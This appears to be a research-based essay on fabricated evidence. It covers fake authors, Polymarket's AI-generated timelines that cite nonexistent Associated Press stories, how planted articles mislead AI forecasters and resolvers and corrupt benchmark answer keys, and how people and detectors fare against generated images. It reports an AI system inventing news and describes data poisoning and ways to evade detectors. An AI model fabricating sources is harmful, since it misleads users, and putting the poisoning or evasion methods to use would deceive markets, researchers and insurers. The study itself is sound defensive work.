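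Payment has exposed some of these writers. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, reports that *Wired* became suspicious when Blanchard insisted on an unusual payment method, and that the Mississippi Free Press caught another fake author through an invoice in a different name. A forger can invent a biography but still needs a real account to receive the fee. Asking for proof of identity before commissioning an article could catch forgers early enough to prevent the damage. It wouldn't help with impostors who don't want a fee, such as fake experts whose quotes bring a company publicity. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, describes a widely quoted psychology expert who was also the "expert in residence" of a website selling art materials.

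Journalists invented sources long before AI, and the American reporters Stephen Glass and Jayson Blair became notorious for it around the turn of the century. But they had to get staff jobs first, and each could write only so many stories. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* summarises an investigation of a company that bought dozens of legitimate publications and ran thousands of articles under more than 50 author names, many with fabricated credentials. The company later admitted that the names did not belong to real people.

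An article can be accurate even if its author is an impostor. In June 2026, *Science* published an article about heartbeats and the brain by someone posing as the British journalist Caroline Williams. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* describes the story as accurate, though *Science* removed it three months later. The real Williams now wonders how many editors have blacklisted her. Brendan Maher, an editor at *Nature*, said he has to distrust anyone new who approaches him. Unknown writers with honest proposals therefore face more suspicion, as do insurance customers with genuine losses.

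### The news stories that Polymarket's AI invented

Fabricated reports sometimes appear without anyone intending to deceive. Polymarket shows an AI-generated timeline of related news below the odds on some of its markets. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism downloaded the timelines of every market that had one and at least $1 million at stake, which gave them 152 markets and more than 65,000 entries. They found 353 links that were supposed to lead to Associated Press stories, and the agency confirmed that none was authentic, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026).

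One entry falsely described Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as a 2028 presidential candidate. According to another, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, lost his re-election bid in July 2025, and according to a later one, he won it in September. The entries also attributed movements in the odds to each event. Those movements came from real trades, so a reader who checks the price chart will find that it matches the timeline, even though the stated causes are false.

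If each false link appeared once, the links affected only about half a percent of the entries. But the count covers a single news agency, and the errors were concentrated in election markets. The researchers also found more than a thousand citations of Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites. In May, one entry credited the *Financial Times* with reporting that the United States and Iran had reached a deal, but the link led to a Pravda site. The newspaper had written that the two sides were "edging closer".

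Polymarket labels the timelines as experimental and says they are not used to settle markets. The audit doesn't show that anyone lost money by believing them. But a trader who believed an invented story could move the odds. Polymarket has an agreement with Dow Jones to supply those odds to *The Wall Street Journal* and *Barron's*, so the story could affect figures those publications print.

Polymarket's human-run accounts have also made errors. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket Affiliates Are Spreading Misinformation on X* (2026) identified at least eleven news-style accounts that were affiliated with the company or said they worked with it. One of them, which averages more than 200 million views a month, got over 20 million views on a misleading post that said Donald Trump was considering eliminating NASA. A person can produce a post like this just by reading someone else's report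 carelessly.

### One error, counted three times

Bass's spokesman, Alex Stack, said that campaign leaders had reviewed Median's memo and judged the poll legitimate because "multiple news outlets" had reported on it, according to LAist. Those outlets had no evidence apart from the fabricated poll itself, so their reports did not corroborate it.

A resolver who can't tell copied news reports from independent ones can become much too confident that an event happened. Suppose the resolver initially gives the event a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and a report is ten times as likely to appear if the event happened as if it didn't. Three independent reports multiply the odds by ten three times, to 1,000 to 9, a probability of 99%. But if the second and third outlets copied the first, their reports add no evidence, and the odds should be only 10 to 9, a probability of 53%.

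Copying is common because it takes little effort. After *Wired* published Blanchard's invented story about couples who married inside video games, Mashable and Fast Company followed it up. Blanchard also used her published articles as references when she approached new editors. Government departments can also spread copied claims. In January 2026, Polymarket's X account posted that Minnesota was set to lose a seat in Congress because of deportations, apparently based on a conservative commentator's headline. The Department of Homeland Security amplified the post before Polymarket deleted it, according to Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem*. A reader could have counted the commentator, Polymarket and the department as three separate sources.

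Any market that settles on a "consensus of credible reporting", and any dataset that takes its answers from the press, is vulnerable when a dozen outlets rely on one reporter. Someone who wants a different answer then has only one person to bribe or threaten, as Emanuel Fabian discovered. American federal courts are more careful and generally want to hear from someone who saw the event. Under their rules of evidence, a newspaper needs no witness to prove it is genuine, but its articles usually count as hearsay if a party offers them to prove that the reported events took place. A resolver could apply the same principle by tracing each report to its origin and counting origins instead of headlines, though this takes far longer.

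### Dismissing genuine evidence

People can also mistake real material for fake, which can be just as useful to someone with something to hide. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. As the public learns how easy fakes are to make, such denials become more believable, even when they come from someone who has never used an image generator.

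The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in the *American Political Science Review*. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then saw an invented response in which the politician called the story false. Some responses stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, while others blamed political opponents and appealed to loyalty. Both kinds increased support for the politician, and they worked better than an apology or silence.

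The denials worked against written reports of a scandal but had little effect when participants saw it on video. So the clearest evidence for the liar's dividend comes from text, which was always easy to invent, and politicians could have gained much of this benefit without AI. The result for video is reassuring but may be out of date, because the experiments took place before anyone could buy a convincing clip for a dollar. Viewers who have since been fooled by fake videos a few times might be more willing to believe a denial.

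The experiments also leave out what journalists do next. Participants saw a denial and gave their opinion at once, whereas a real politician has to face follow-up questions, other witnesses and perhaps the person who filmed the scene. A newsroom can prepare for a denial by keeping the original file, recording interviews and finding a second witness before it publishes. Some cameras can now digitally sign a photograph when they take it, which may also help. An editor would do much of this anyway to catch a fake. But an editor who skipped it because the picture was obviously genuine will have little evidence to offer if the politician says it was generated.

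## Can AI evaluation datasets trust answers taken from the news?

A false news report can also end up in the answer key of a test for AI models. Researchers who measure how well models forecast events record an answer to each question, often from the press, and score every forecast against it. People have less reason to cheat than on a prediction market because no money is at stake. But researchers may settle thousands of questions at once, usually without contacting any witnesses.

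### Why the tests use future events

The answers to most AI tests existed before the test began, so a model may have seen them in its training data. But it can't have memorised the result of an election that takes place next month. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the ideal test as one where models forecast events that haven't happened yet and are scored once the outcomes are known. The drawback is that this can take months or years.

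Researchers who need results quickly ask about past events instead and try to hide everything published after a chosen date. This often fails because search engines don't apply date limits reliably. A web page can keep its old date after someone updates it, and the engine ranks old pages using newer information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded anything after 2018, the results still prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

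The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 includes in a test an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have an answer in 2025 only if she had already died. A model that knows when the test was written can infer the answer without forecasting.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how much later searches reveal about the outcomes of forecasting questions. They recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions while the markets were open, then repeated the searches with date filters after the markets settled. For up to 92% of the questions, the later results virtually stated the outcome.

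Future events avoid these problems, but somebody then has to establish the outcome of each one.

### How a program writes and settles 1,499 questions

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents both to write forecasting questions and to settle them. These agents are programs in which a language model searches the web and decides what to do next. One agent suggested questions about the future from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, and another wrote precise rules for what would count as "yes". Other agents checked that each question was worth asking, had an unambiguous answer and could be settled by a machine. These checks and the removal of duplicates cut 14,073 drafts to 1,499 questions, due to settle between mid-October and the end of December 2025. One question was whether the International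 Monetary Fund would complete a review of its loan to Pakistan, and another was whether Coco Gauff would be the women's tennis player of the year.

In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 broke the ties. An expert forecaster then settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and disagreed with the system on four. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of their questions were verifiable and that the system settled about 95% correctly. Because the expert checked only 100 questions, the true error rate could plausibly be between 1.6% and 9.8%.

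In two of the four errors, the system recorded "yes" instead of "no" or the reverse. In the other two, it answered a question it should have cancelled because the necessary data wasn't available. On their own, the Gemini agents would not have cancelled any questions. They tended to accept the snippets in Google's results without checking whether the rules allowed that source.

The Gemini agents also struggled to show that something had not happened. For example, they wrongly answered a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions lists. Newspapers would have reported a US attack on Greenland, but a few new names on a list may attract no coverage, so a lack of reports doesn't show that no names were added. The reliable way to answer the question was to search the sanctions database, which many AI agents find difficult because it means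 filling in a form.

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *CruxBench*, which tested how well models choose informative questions about the future. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to settle those questions from news articles. People checked about 20 questions from each model and found 96.9% of the answers correct. But the checkers also read Claude's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

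Other datasets copy their answers from prediction markets. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, the widely used test ForecastBench takes questions from Polymarket and similar sites. ForecastGym records the outcomes that Polymarket and Kalshi declare. If a bettor tampers with an outcome, a dataset can therefore copy the false result. Tao and colleagues exclude disputed and ambiguous outcomes, which should remove many bad answers but would leave in any false outcome that nobody disputed.

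### What a few wrong answers do to the scores

Forecasting tests usually use the *Brier score*, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A model that gives an 80% chance to an event that happens has an error of 0.20 and scores 0.04. If the answer key wrongly lists the outcome as 0, the error becomes 0.80 and the score 0.64.

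Let e be the model's true error and ε the share of answers that are reversed at random. The model scores e² on the correct answers and (1 − e)² on the reversed ones, so its expected score is

(1 − ε)e² + ε(1 − e)² = e² + ε(1 − 2e)

With a perfect answer key, a careful forecaster with an error of 0.05 on every question has a mean squared error of 0.0025, and a weaker one with an error of 0.20 has a mean squared error of 0.04, a gap of 0.0375. If 5% of the answers are wrong, they score 0.0475 and 0.07, and the gap shrinks to 0.0225. The careful forecaster still wins, but its lead is 40% smaller, so researchers need more questions to be sure which is better.

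Random errors in the answers can even reverse the ranking of two very good forecasters, penalising the better one for justified confidence. This happens when the two forecasters' own errors add up to less than 2ε, twice the share of wrong answers. With 5% of answers wrong, a forecaster with an error of 0.02 scores 0.0484, while one with an error of 0.06 gets a better (lower) score of 0.0476.

Current models are far less accurate than that on hard questions. In the test by Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149. If each model had been off by the same amount on every question, about 0.37 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5, reversing 5% of the answers would shrink the gap between their scores by only about 13%. The true share of reversed answers was probably lower than 5%, since only two of the 100 checked answers were reversed. Random errors in the answers are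 tolerable at this rate for now, but they will matter more as forecasters improve.

### Why a planted answer does more damage

A planted report can favour forecasters who were misled by it, whereas random errors in the answer key don't favour any particular forecaster. Suppose false reports determine 5% of the answers and were already circulating when the models made their forecasts. If a weaker model's forecasts reflect those reports and a more careful model's don't, the weaker model will be as close to the answer key on those questions as on the rest.

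| Answer key | Careful forecaster | Weaker forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| All answers correct | 0.0025 | 0.0400 |
| 5% reversed at random | 0.0475 | 0.0700 |
| 5% decided by false reports that the weaker forecaster believes | 0.0475 | 0.0400 |

The weaker forecaster now scores better, although the careful one was closer to the truth on every question. When two models are nearly equal, the ranking can reverse with far fewer than 5% of the answers taken from false reports. If their errors are 0.19 and 0.20 and the false reports deceive only the weaker model, 0.63% of the answers is enough, or about ten questions in a set of 1,499.

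Nobody seems to have documented a planted report in a forecasting dataset. An AI company could in theory plant fake reports to improve its ranking, but it would have to know the questions and influence both the resolver and its own model. A fake made for another purpose, such as moving a market or winning an election, seems more likely to end up in a dataset.

The same false answers could also affect training. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained models on about 52,000 forecasting questions made from some 248,000 articles by CNN, *Forbes*, the *Irish Times* and two other outlets. A language model wrote each question and copied the answer word for word from the article. A second model checked that the article supported the answer. The forecasting model then got a reward for matching that answer.

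One of the sample questions is who will become prime minister of Ukraine. Under its rules, the answer should come from an official announcement by the Ukrainian parliament, but the recorded answer comes from a live blog in *The Guardian*. The answer is correct. If the blog had been wrong, checking the answer against the same blog would not have revealed the error, and training on the question would have rewarded a model for predicting something that never happened.

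A single invented article can produce at most one of the 52,000 questions, so it would hardly change the model. But an error repeated across many articles could affect it. For example, if an outlet regularly reported rumours of resignations as fact, the model might learn to expect too many resignations. When Chandak and colleagues left in the many questions whose wording hinted at the answer, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for hints.

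### One false article among thousands

A resolver that finds a false report can usually also find true ones, so it matters how models choose between them. Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Web* with four invented worlds containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The people, laws and companies were fictional, so the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. Shah and Ozgur also removed any question that GPT-5 could answer at least half the time without searching. Each model attempted the remaining 587 questions ten times under each condition.

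In the ordinary condition, the search tool returned the most relevant articles. In the other condition, a false article appeared at the top of the first set of results, and everything else remained available. One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law on AI agents. At least four separate articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million, while the false one gave $8.7 million and cited a study that didn't exist.

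| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models answered almost no questions correctly, with or without the false article. All the models had instructions to be sceptical and compare sources, and could use up to 100 rounds of searching and reading. But GPT-5 used its tools about as often with the false article (6.6 times per question) as without it (6.5), and the models remained confident when they were wrong. In some attempts, GPT-5 read several true articles and still gave the false figure.

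People did much better with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one of the worlds, they got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it. The sample is small, but it shows that the questions were answerable and that comparing sources was usually enough to answer them correctly.

Shah and Ozgur always put the false article first in the list, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from its position. The fictional setting may also have made the models easier to mislead, since a model can sometimes reject a false claim about the real world using what it learned in training. The models are also all old by late-2026 standards.

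### Forecasts that follow the latest report

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) had small open models forecast the answers to 500 settled questions about real events from ForecastBench. The models had access to 17.4 million news articles, limited to those a web crawler had collected by the forecast date. Lu and Zhang then added fabricated articles to their private copy of the archive and compared the forecasts.

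One article pushed 56% of eligible forecasts, those that started on the side it opposed, across the 50% line. Some of that movement would have happened anyway, because the models' answers vary from run to run. When Lu and Zhang simply ran the test twice, 12% of forecasts crossed the line. As another control, they added five balanced articles on the same topic, which moved 30% of eligible forecasts from below the line to above it. So part of the effect came from giving the model more to read, but the slanted content clearly added to it.

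The publisher's name made almost no difference. The average forecast moved by 21 or 22 percentage points whether Lu and Zhang labelled the same articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets that appeared most often in the archive. The models apparently didn't give an unknown website less weight than Reuters, as an editor would.

The models were also poor forecasters to begin with. Only 15% of the events happened, so a program that answered "15%" to every question would have scored 0.127. The best model, with access to genuine news, scored 0.184, which is considerably worse. Models that forecast this badly may be unusually easy to mislead, and Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger ones might be harder to mislead.

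### Are the 2026 models harder to fool?

A test suggests that newer models aren't much harder to fool. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, published in November 2026, Zhang and Stadie used GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other models. A fabricated article among the five passages a model read reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that had pointed the opposite way from the article. Four of the models also answered questions from prediction markets and ForecastBench, where the fabricated article reversed 74% of such forecasts.

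Zhang and Stadie used good controls. When the fabricated article was in the archive but the model didn't come across it, only 5% of the opposing forecasts on the second set of questions changed sides. Adding a genuine article that the model hadn't seen changed 17% of all forecasts on those questions, compared with 52% for a fabricated one. Politics was the most vulnerable subject, with 88% of opposing forecasts reversed, and sport the least, with 51%.

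The models could recognise the fakes to some extent. When Zhang and Stadie showed them passages one at a time and asked whether each was fabricated, they flagged 98% of the fabricated articles, but also 46% of the genuine news, because they had no way to check recent events. While forecasting, the models rarely mentioned that a passage might be fabricated.

Searching more widely can increase the risk. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems that run many searches for each question. The rebuilt systems found the fabricated article in about 90% of runs, while a simpler system that searched once found it in 17%. But the archives held only a few thousand passages, so a single article would probably be harder to find on the open web.

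Researchers who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the models were working normally. On the share-price questions, the models predicted the right direction 48% of the time without the fabricated article and 52% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But with the article, they were right 86% of the time when it happened to point the right way and only 15% of the time when it didn't.

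### Forecasters are not resolvers

None of these experiments tested a resolver, the program that settles a dataset's questions. A forecaster reads about an event before its outcome is known, when there may be nothing to contradict a false report, while a resolver works afterwards and can often consult an official result and dozens of articles. The figures for forecasters therefore probably overstate how easily a resolver would be misled about an election or a football match. For an obscure regulatory decision, a resolver may find only one article and could be as easy to mislead as a forecaster.

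The task in *Synthetic Web* is closer to a resolver's job, because its questions had definite answers and the true evidence could be found. The results suggest that a resolver could fail even when most of the evidence is sound. One false article could mislead all three of the Gemini agents that Bosse and colleagues used, as it could AI resolvers in prediction markets.

A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could take several hundred settled questions, add one fabricated report to the material that a resolver searches, and count how many answers change. As a control, they would add a genuine but uninformative article instead. They would need to include both famous and obscure events, since the average could hide a large difference between them.

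Resolvers can also make mistakes when every report is true. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that search agents' accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points when they read true articles that answered a slightly different question from the one asked. A resolver could similarly use October's inflation figure to settle a question about November.

Errors in the question can do even more harm. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that leading chatbots correctly answered over 90% of well-formed questions about recent news. When the questions contained errors, Grok 4 got 70% right and GPT-5 only 19%, barely better than guessing among the six options. Checking a question's wording may therefore prevent more wrong answers than looking for fabricated articles would in the same time.

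### Use official records where they exist

A resolver depends less on the press when the question names an official figure. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) bases many of its 287 questions on scheduled publications such as company earnings and central bank decisions. One question is whether the first estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, and the Office for National Statistics' release of August 13 determines the answer. Naming the first estimate avoids a dispute if the office later revises the figure.

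Evidence from a different kind of test also favours structured records. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 tasks that AI agents had supposedly failed while operating websites and desktop software. Of those verdicts, 15.3% were wrong, because either the scoring program had rejected a valid result or the task was impossible. Five of 23 verdicts were wrong in a test that relied on the open web, compared with none of 24 in a test that checked specific fields in a business database. The samples are small and include only recorded failures, so they don't give an overall error rate.

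Official data can still be corrupted at the source. The suspected tampering at Charles de Gaulle airport could pay off because those bets depended on the day's highest temperature reading. Heating a thermometer by 5°C for 12 minutes raises the daily average by only about 0.04°C. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) lists a ForecastBench question that uses this average, about whether it will be higher at Orly, near Paris, on one date than on another. Dataset designers can often make tampering harder by choosing a different statistic.

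The main drawback of relying on official data releases instead of news is a narrower test. Bosse and colleagues turned to the news because questions from regular data releases tend to be trivial or to resemble one another. Official data can also be missing. One question in the study's human check had no answer because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

### Keep the evidence and wait

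Dated archives let researchers check what a model could have known. Wang and colleagues use about 20 million news pages that a web crawler captured before the date of the forecasts, so nobody can substitute a later version. An archive keeps false articles along with true ones, but it also keeps the evidence needed to find the mistakes.

Resolvers should save their evidence too. Bosse and colleagues describe a question about whether the US transport department would list certain grants on its website by the end of December. Gemini looked at the January version of the page, saw an update date within the right period and settled the question without checking further. With some prompts, Opus looked up archived copies from the relevant weeks. Requiring a saved copy of each source would also expose citations of articles that don't exist, like the Associated Press stories in Polymarket's timelines.

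Researchers can reduce errors by saving the evidence when a question closes and deciding the answer later. Bosse and colleagues settled their questions at least two weeks after the last closing date. That would have been long enough for the false advance to disappear from the map of Myrnohrad and for Median Strategies to admit that it had invented its polls, but *Science* took three months to remove the article by the false Caroline Williams. Waiting causes far fewer problems for a dataset than for a market, because no bettors are waiting for their winnings, but it delays the results. Researchers could publish provisional scores after two weeks and check the answers again after six months.

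### Check a sample and publish the corrections

Settling all 1,499 questions by hand, at 13 minutes each, would take about 325 hours. Checking 100 would take about 22 hours and give a rough estimate of the error rate. Checking 400 would take about 87 hours, and if 4% of the answers in that sample were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 2.5% and 6.5%.

Researchers could also check every question on which the resolvers disagreed, which would have taken about 28 hours for the 131 questions in the Bosse dataset. They would still need to check a random sample to catch wrong answers that the resolvers agreed on.

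Even a good random sample will usually miss rare fakes. If one answer in a thousand comes from a planted report, a check of 100 answers has less than a 10% chance of including even one. The checker also has to look beyond the article the resolver used, or the same report may fool both of them. A sensible compromise is to check some answers chosen at random and others chosen because they depend on a single source.

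When a checker finds a mistake, a dataset can change the answer and score everyone again, which a prediction market usually can't do. This requires researchers to keep the original forecasts and number each version of the dataset, so that readers know which answers produced a given ranking. They should also report how much the correction changes the results. Zhang and Stadie discovered after their experiment that four of their fabricated articles broke the study's rules. They marked the four in their data and reported that leaving them out changed the main results by less than one percentage point.

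Publishers sometimes correct errors before a dataset's maintainers do. Chandak and colleagues store a link to the source article with each question, so a program could revisit the links every month and flag any article its publisher had withdrawn or amended. A person would then have to read only the flagged articles and decide whether the answers were still correct.

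## Can people or software recognise a generated image?

Editors, adjusters and people who check datasets sometimes have only the picture to judge by. They can look for visible flaws or run a detector. Neither method is reliable against the best current generators, although people and software tend to make different mistakes.

### What radiologists missed

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, showed four radiologists 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 fakes made with image models from OpenAI and Google. The radiologists saw the images one at a time and didn't know how many were fake. They caught 45.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real X-rays.

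The radiologists caught 56.1% of the fakes generated from a written description alone, but only 34.0% of those generated from a description and a healthy person's X-ray, perhaps because more of the real anatomy and texture carried over. The second method is closer to editing a real photograph of a car to add a dent.

People also catch fewer fakes when they aren't looking for them. In a study led by Mickael Tordjman, 17 radiologists rated the technical quality of a set of X-rays without knowing that ChatGPT had made some of them. Only 41% said afterwards that they had noticed AI-generated images, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). After a warning, they judged 75% of the images correctly on average. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% and did not correlate with years of experience. An adjuster working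 through ordinary claims is more like the radiologists before the warning, so people probably catch fewer fakes at work than in experiments that warn them.

### Dents, receipts and parcels

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in everyday disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars, receipts and delivered parcels. They used six generators to imitate each one. Then 136 people with no forensic training judged 20 images each, half of them real. Excluding "unsure" answers, they were right 64.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They mistook 34.6% of the fakes for real photographs and 35.8% of the real photographs for fakes.

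Detection rates depended heavily on the generator. Participants recognised 93.0% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, no better than chance. The researchers used one image per request, whereas a fraudster could generate several and choose the most convincing.

Participants did worst on real receipts and lists, calling 51.3% of them fake. They often pointed to creases, blurred print or uneven edges, all of which are normal on thermal paper. One person rejected a receipt because it was "warped, not a clean rectangle". An expert told CBS News, in *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026), that obvious flaws such as distorted fingers have largely disappeared from generated images. People who look for flaws may therefore find them mostly in real photographs.

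Insurers may also be mistaking genuine claim footage for AI-generated footage. Sarah Durkin, who directs investigations at a firm that handles insurance claims, raises this concern in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

Claims professionals don't seem to have much of an advantage. Milliman found that experienced professionals were only 50% accurate on AI-manipulated pictures of car damage, again no better than chance. Yet Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* found that 58% of insurers were very confident that they could detect edits to real photographs or videos, while only 32% were very confident that they could identify a deepfake. Clumsy Photoshop work may explain some of that confidence, but the X-ray results suggest that a good AI edit is harder to spot than a wholly invented picture.

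### Faces, and whether training helps

Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid in which people performed near chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones and rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy.

Later results vary widely. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged 54% accuracy on real photographs and Midjourney images. But in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people averaged 85% on portraits, including fakes from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, so the two results don't contradict each other. A figure for human accuracy means little unless the reader knows which generator made the images and how the researchers selected them.

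Training can help people tell real images from generated ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 American intelligence analysts before and after a 30-minute lesson. Their accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points from 72%. Most of the gain came from real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14 points, while the change on generated images was too small to distinguish from chance. The lesson included real pictures with compression flaws and poor focus, to show that a flaw doesn't prove a picture is fake. Similar training might help people who reject creased receipts. However, the analysts took the second test straight after the lesson, and the fakes came from a 2024 experiment with older generators.

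### How detectors learn, and why they fail

Researchers usually build a detector by training a neural network to separate real images from generated ones, using a large labelled collection of both. Early detectors relied largely on traces of *upsampling*, the step in which a generator enlarges a small, rough image into a detailed one. This can leave faint repeating patterns that the eye misses but that software can find by measuring how brightness varies across the picture. Other detectors pass an image through a generator and measure how much it changes, because a generated image often changes less than a photograph.

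A new generator may leave different or much weaker traces. Compression can also remove traces, because it discards fine detail to save space. In a partly edited photograph, most of the picture may still come from a camera, so there is less for the detector to find. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, confirms that pictures with generated patches are harder to detect.

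Jia and colleagues warn that detectors may learn how researchers handled the training files instead of how generators make images. For example, if all the real pictures in a training set are compressed and all the fakes are uncompressed, a detector can score perfectly by recognising compression. It would then mistake any compressed fake for a real picture, and messaging apps compress images automatically.

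The table compares results for four detectors. The first three columns, from Jia and colleagues, give accuracy on real and generated images together. The last column gives the share of fake dispute photographs that two of the detectors identified.

| Detector | Standard laboratory test | Unseen generators | Unfamiliar subjects | Fakes caught in dispute photographs (Tan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
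| CNNSpot (2020) | 76.0% | 66.8% | 50.4% | 1.2% |
| UnivFD (2023) | 89.1% | 77.2% | 71.2% | 0% |
| SAFE (2025) | 96.0% | 88.4% | 58.6% | not tested |
| CoDA (2026) | 98.2% | 91.0% | 77.7% | not tested |

UnivFD missed all 1,200 fakes. Tan and colleagues also tried a third detector, which caught 9.2%. They counted an image as flagged only if its score passed 50%. A lower cut-off might have caught more fakes but also flagged more real photographs. The two detectors in the last column are several years old, but the newer ones lost accuracy on unfamiliar subjects too.

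Detectors also struggle with material that people have circulated online. Kamali and colleagues cite a test, Deepfake-Eval-2024, on which leading open-source detectors had F1 scores between 0.41 and 0.77. The F1 score combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Consumer Willingness to Edit Claim Images* (2026) reports that 38% of surveyed insurance claims professionals said their tools missed too many fakes.

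Photographing a generated image from a screen can also hide the traces of its generation. In one test that Jia and colleagues describe, a detector called DRCT scored 89.6% overall but 64.3% on such re-digitised copies. A customer who uses an insurer's app to photograph a fake on a screen may therefore get past the detector as well.

### When someone tries to fool the detector

Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They cite research in which attacks pushed the share of fakes caught below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. In Microsoft's experiments, training a detector on examples of such attacks cut the attacks' success rate from 41% to 2%. Fraudsters who can use a detector can keep adjusting a fake until it passes, so Young and colleagues recommend giving access only to trusted partners,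 limiting how often they can use the detector, and hiding its exact scores.

People can also use an accurate detector to discredit a genuine photograph. They feed the photograph into a generator, which produces a near copy. The detector correctly flags the copy, and they present that result as evidence against the original. A politician who wanted to dismiss an embarrassing photograph could do this in minutes.

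General-purpose AI models tend instead to mistake fakes for real photographs. The four that Tan and colleagues tested never flagged a real photograph, but on average they caught only 44% of the fakes, and 5.9% of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image. All four accepted a picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes, which a human participant rejected, reasoning that nobody would put inedible toast on a plate with good tomatoes. Newer models may do better, but they will also have to judge images from newer generators.

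### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims with photographs, and 1% of the photographs are fake. Its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine photographs (its *false positive rate*). It flags 900 of the 1,000 fakes, but also 4,950 of the 99,000 genuine photographs. Only about 15% of its 5,850 flags are correct.

In general, if q is the share of images that are fake, d the share of fakes caught and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

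qd / (qd + (1 − q)f)

Catching every fake would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 65%, because almost all the photographs are genuine. This share also rises when fakes are more common. If 10% of the photographs were fake, two in three flags would be correct even without either improvement.

Human reviewers would do worse in this example. If they performed like the participants in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, they would catch 654 fakes and reject more than 35,000 genuine photographs, so fewer than 2% of the images they rejected would be fake. Real adjusters would presumably be less suspicious than people who expect fakes, so they would raise fewer false alarms but miss more fakes.

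Small tests can't rule out a harmful false positive rate. The AI models flagged none of the 200 real photographs, but a model that wrongly flags 1.5% of real photographs would still have about a 5% chance of getting that result. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 1,485 of the insurer's genuine photographs. If it also caught 44% of the fakes, fewer than one in four of the photographs it flagged would be fake.

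### What a second check adds

Suppose the insurer then runs a second check on the 5,850 flagged photographs. The second check is as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first check's errors.

| | Fakes flagged | Genuine images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Both checks | 810 | about 248 | 77% |

This is a large improvement, but about 248 honest customers are still under suspicion, and the two checks together miss 190 fakes instead of 100.

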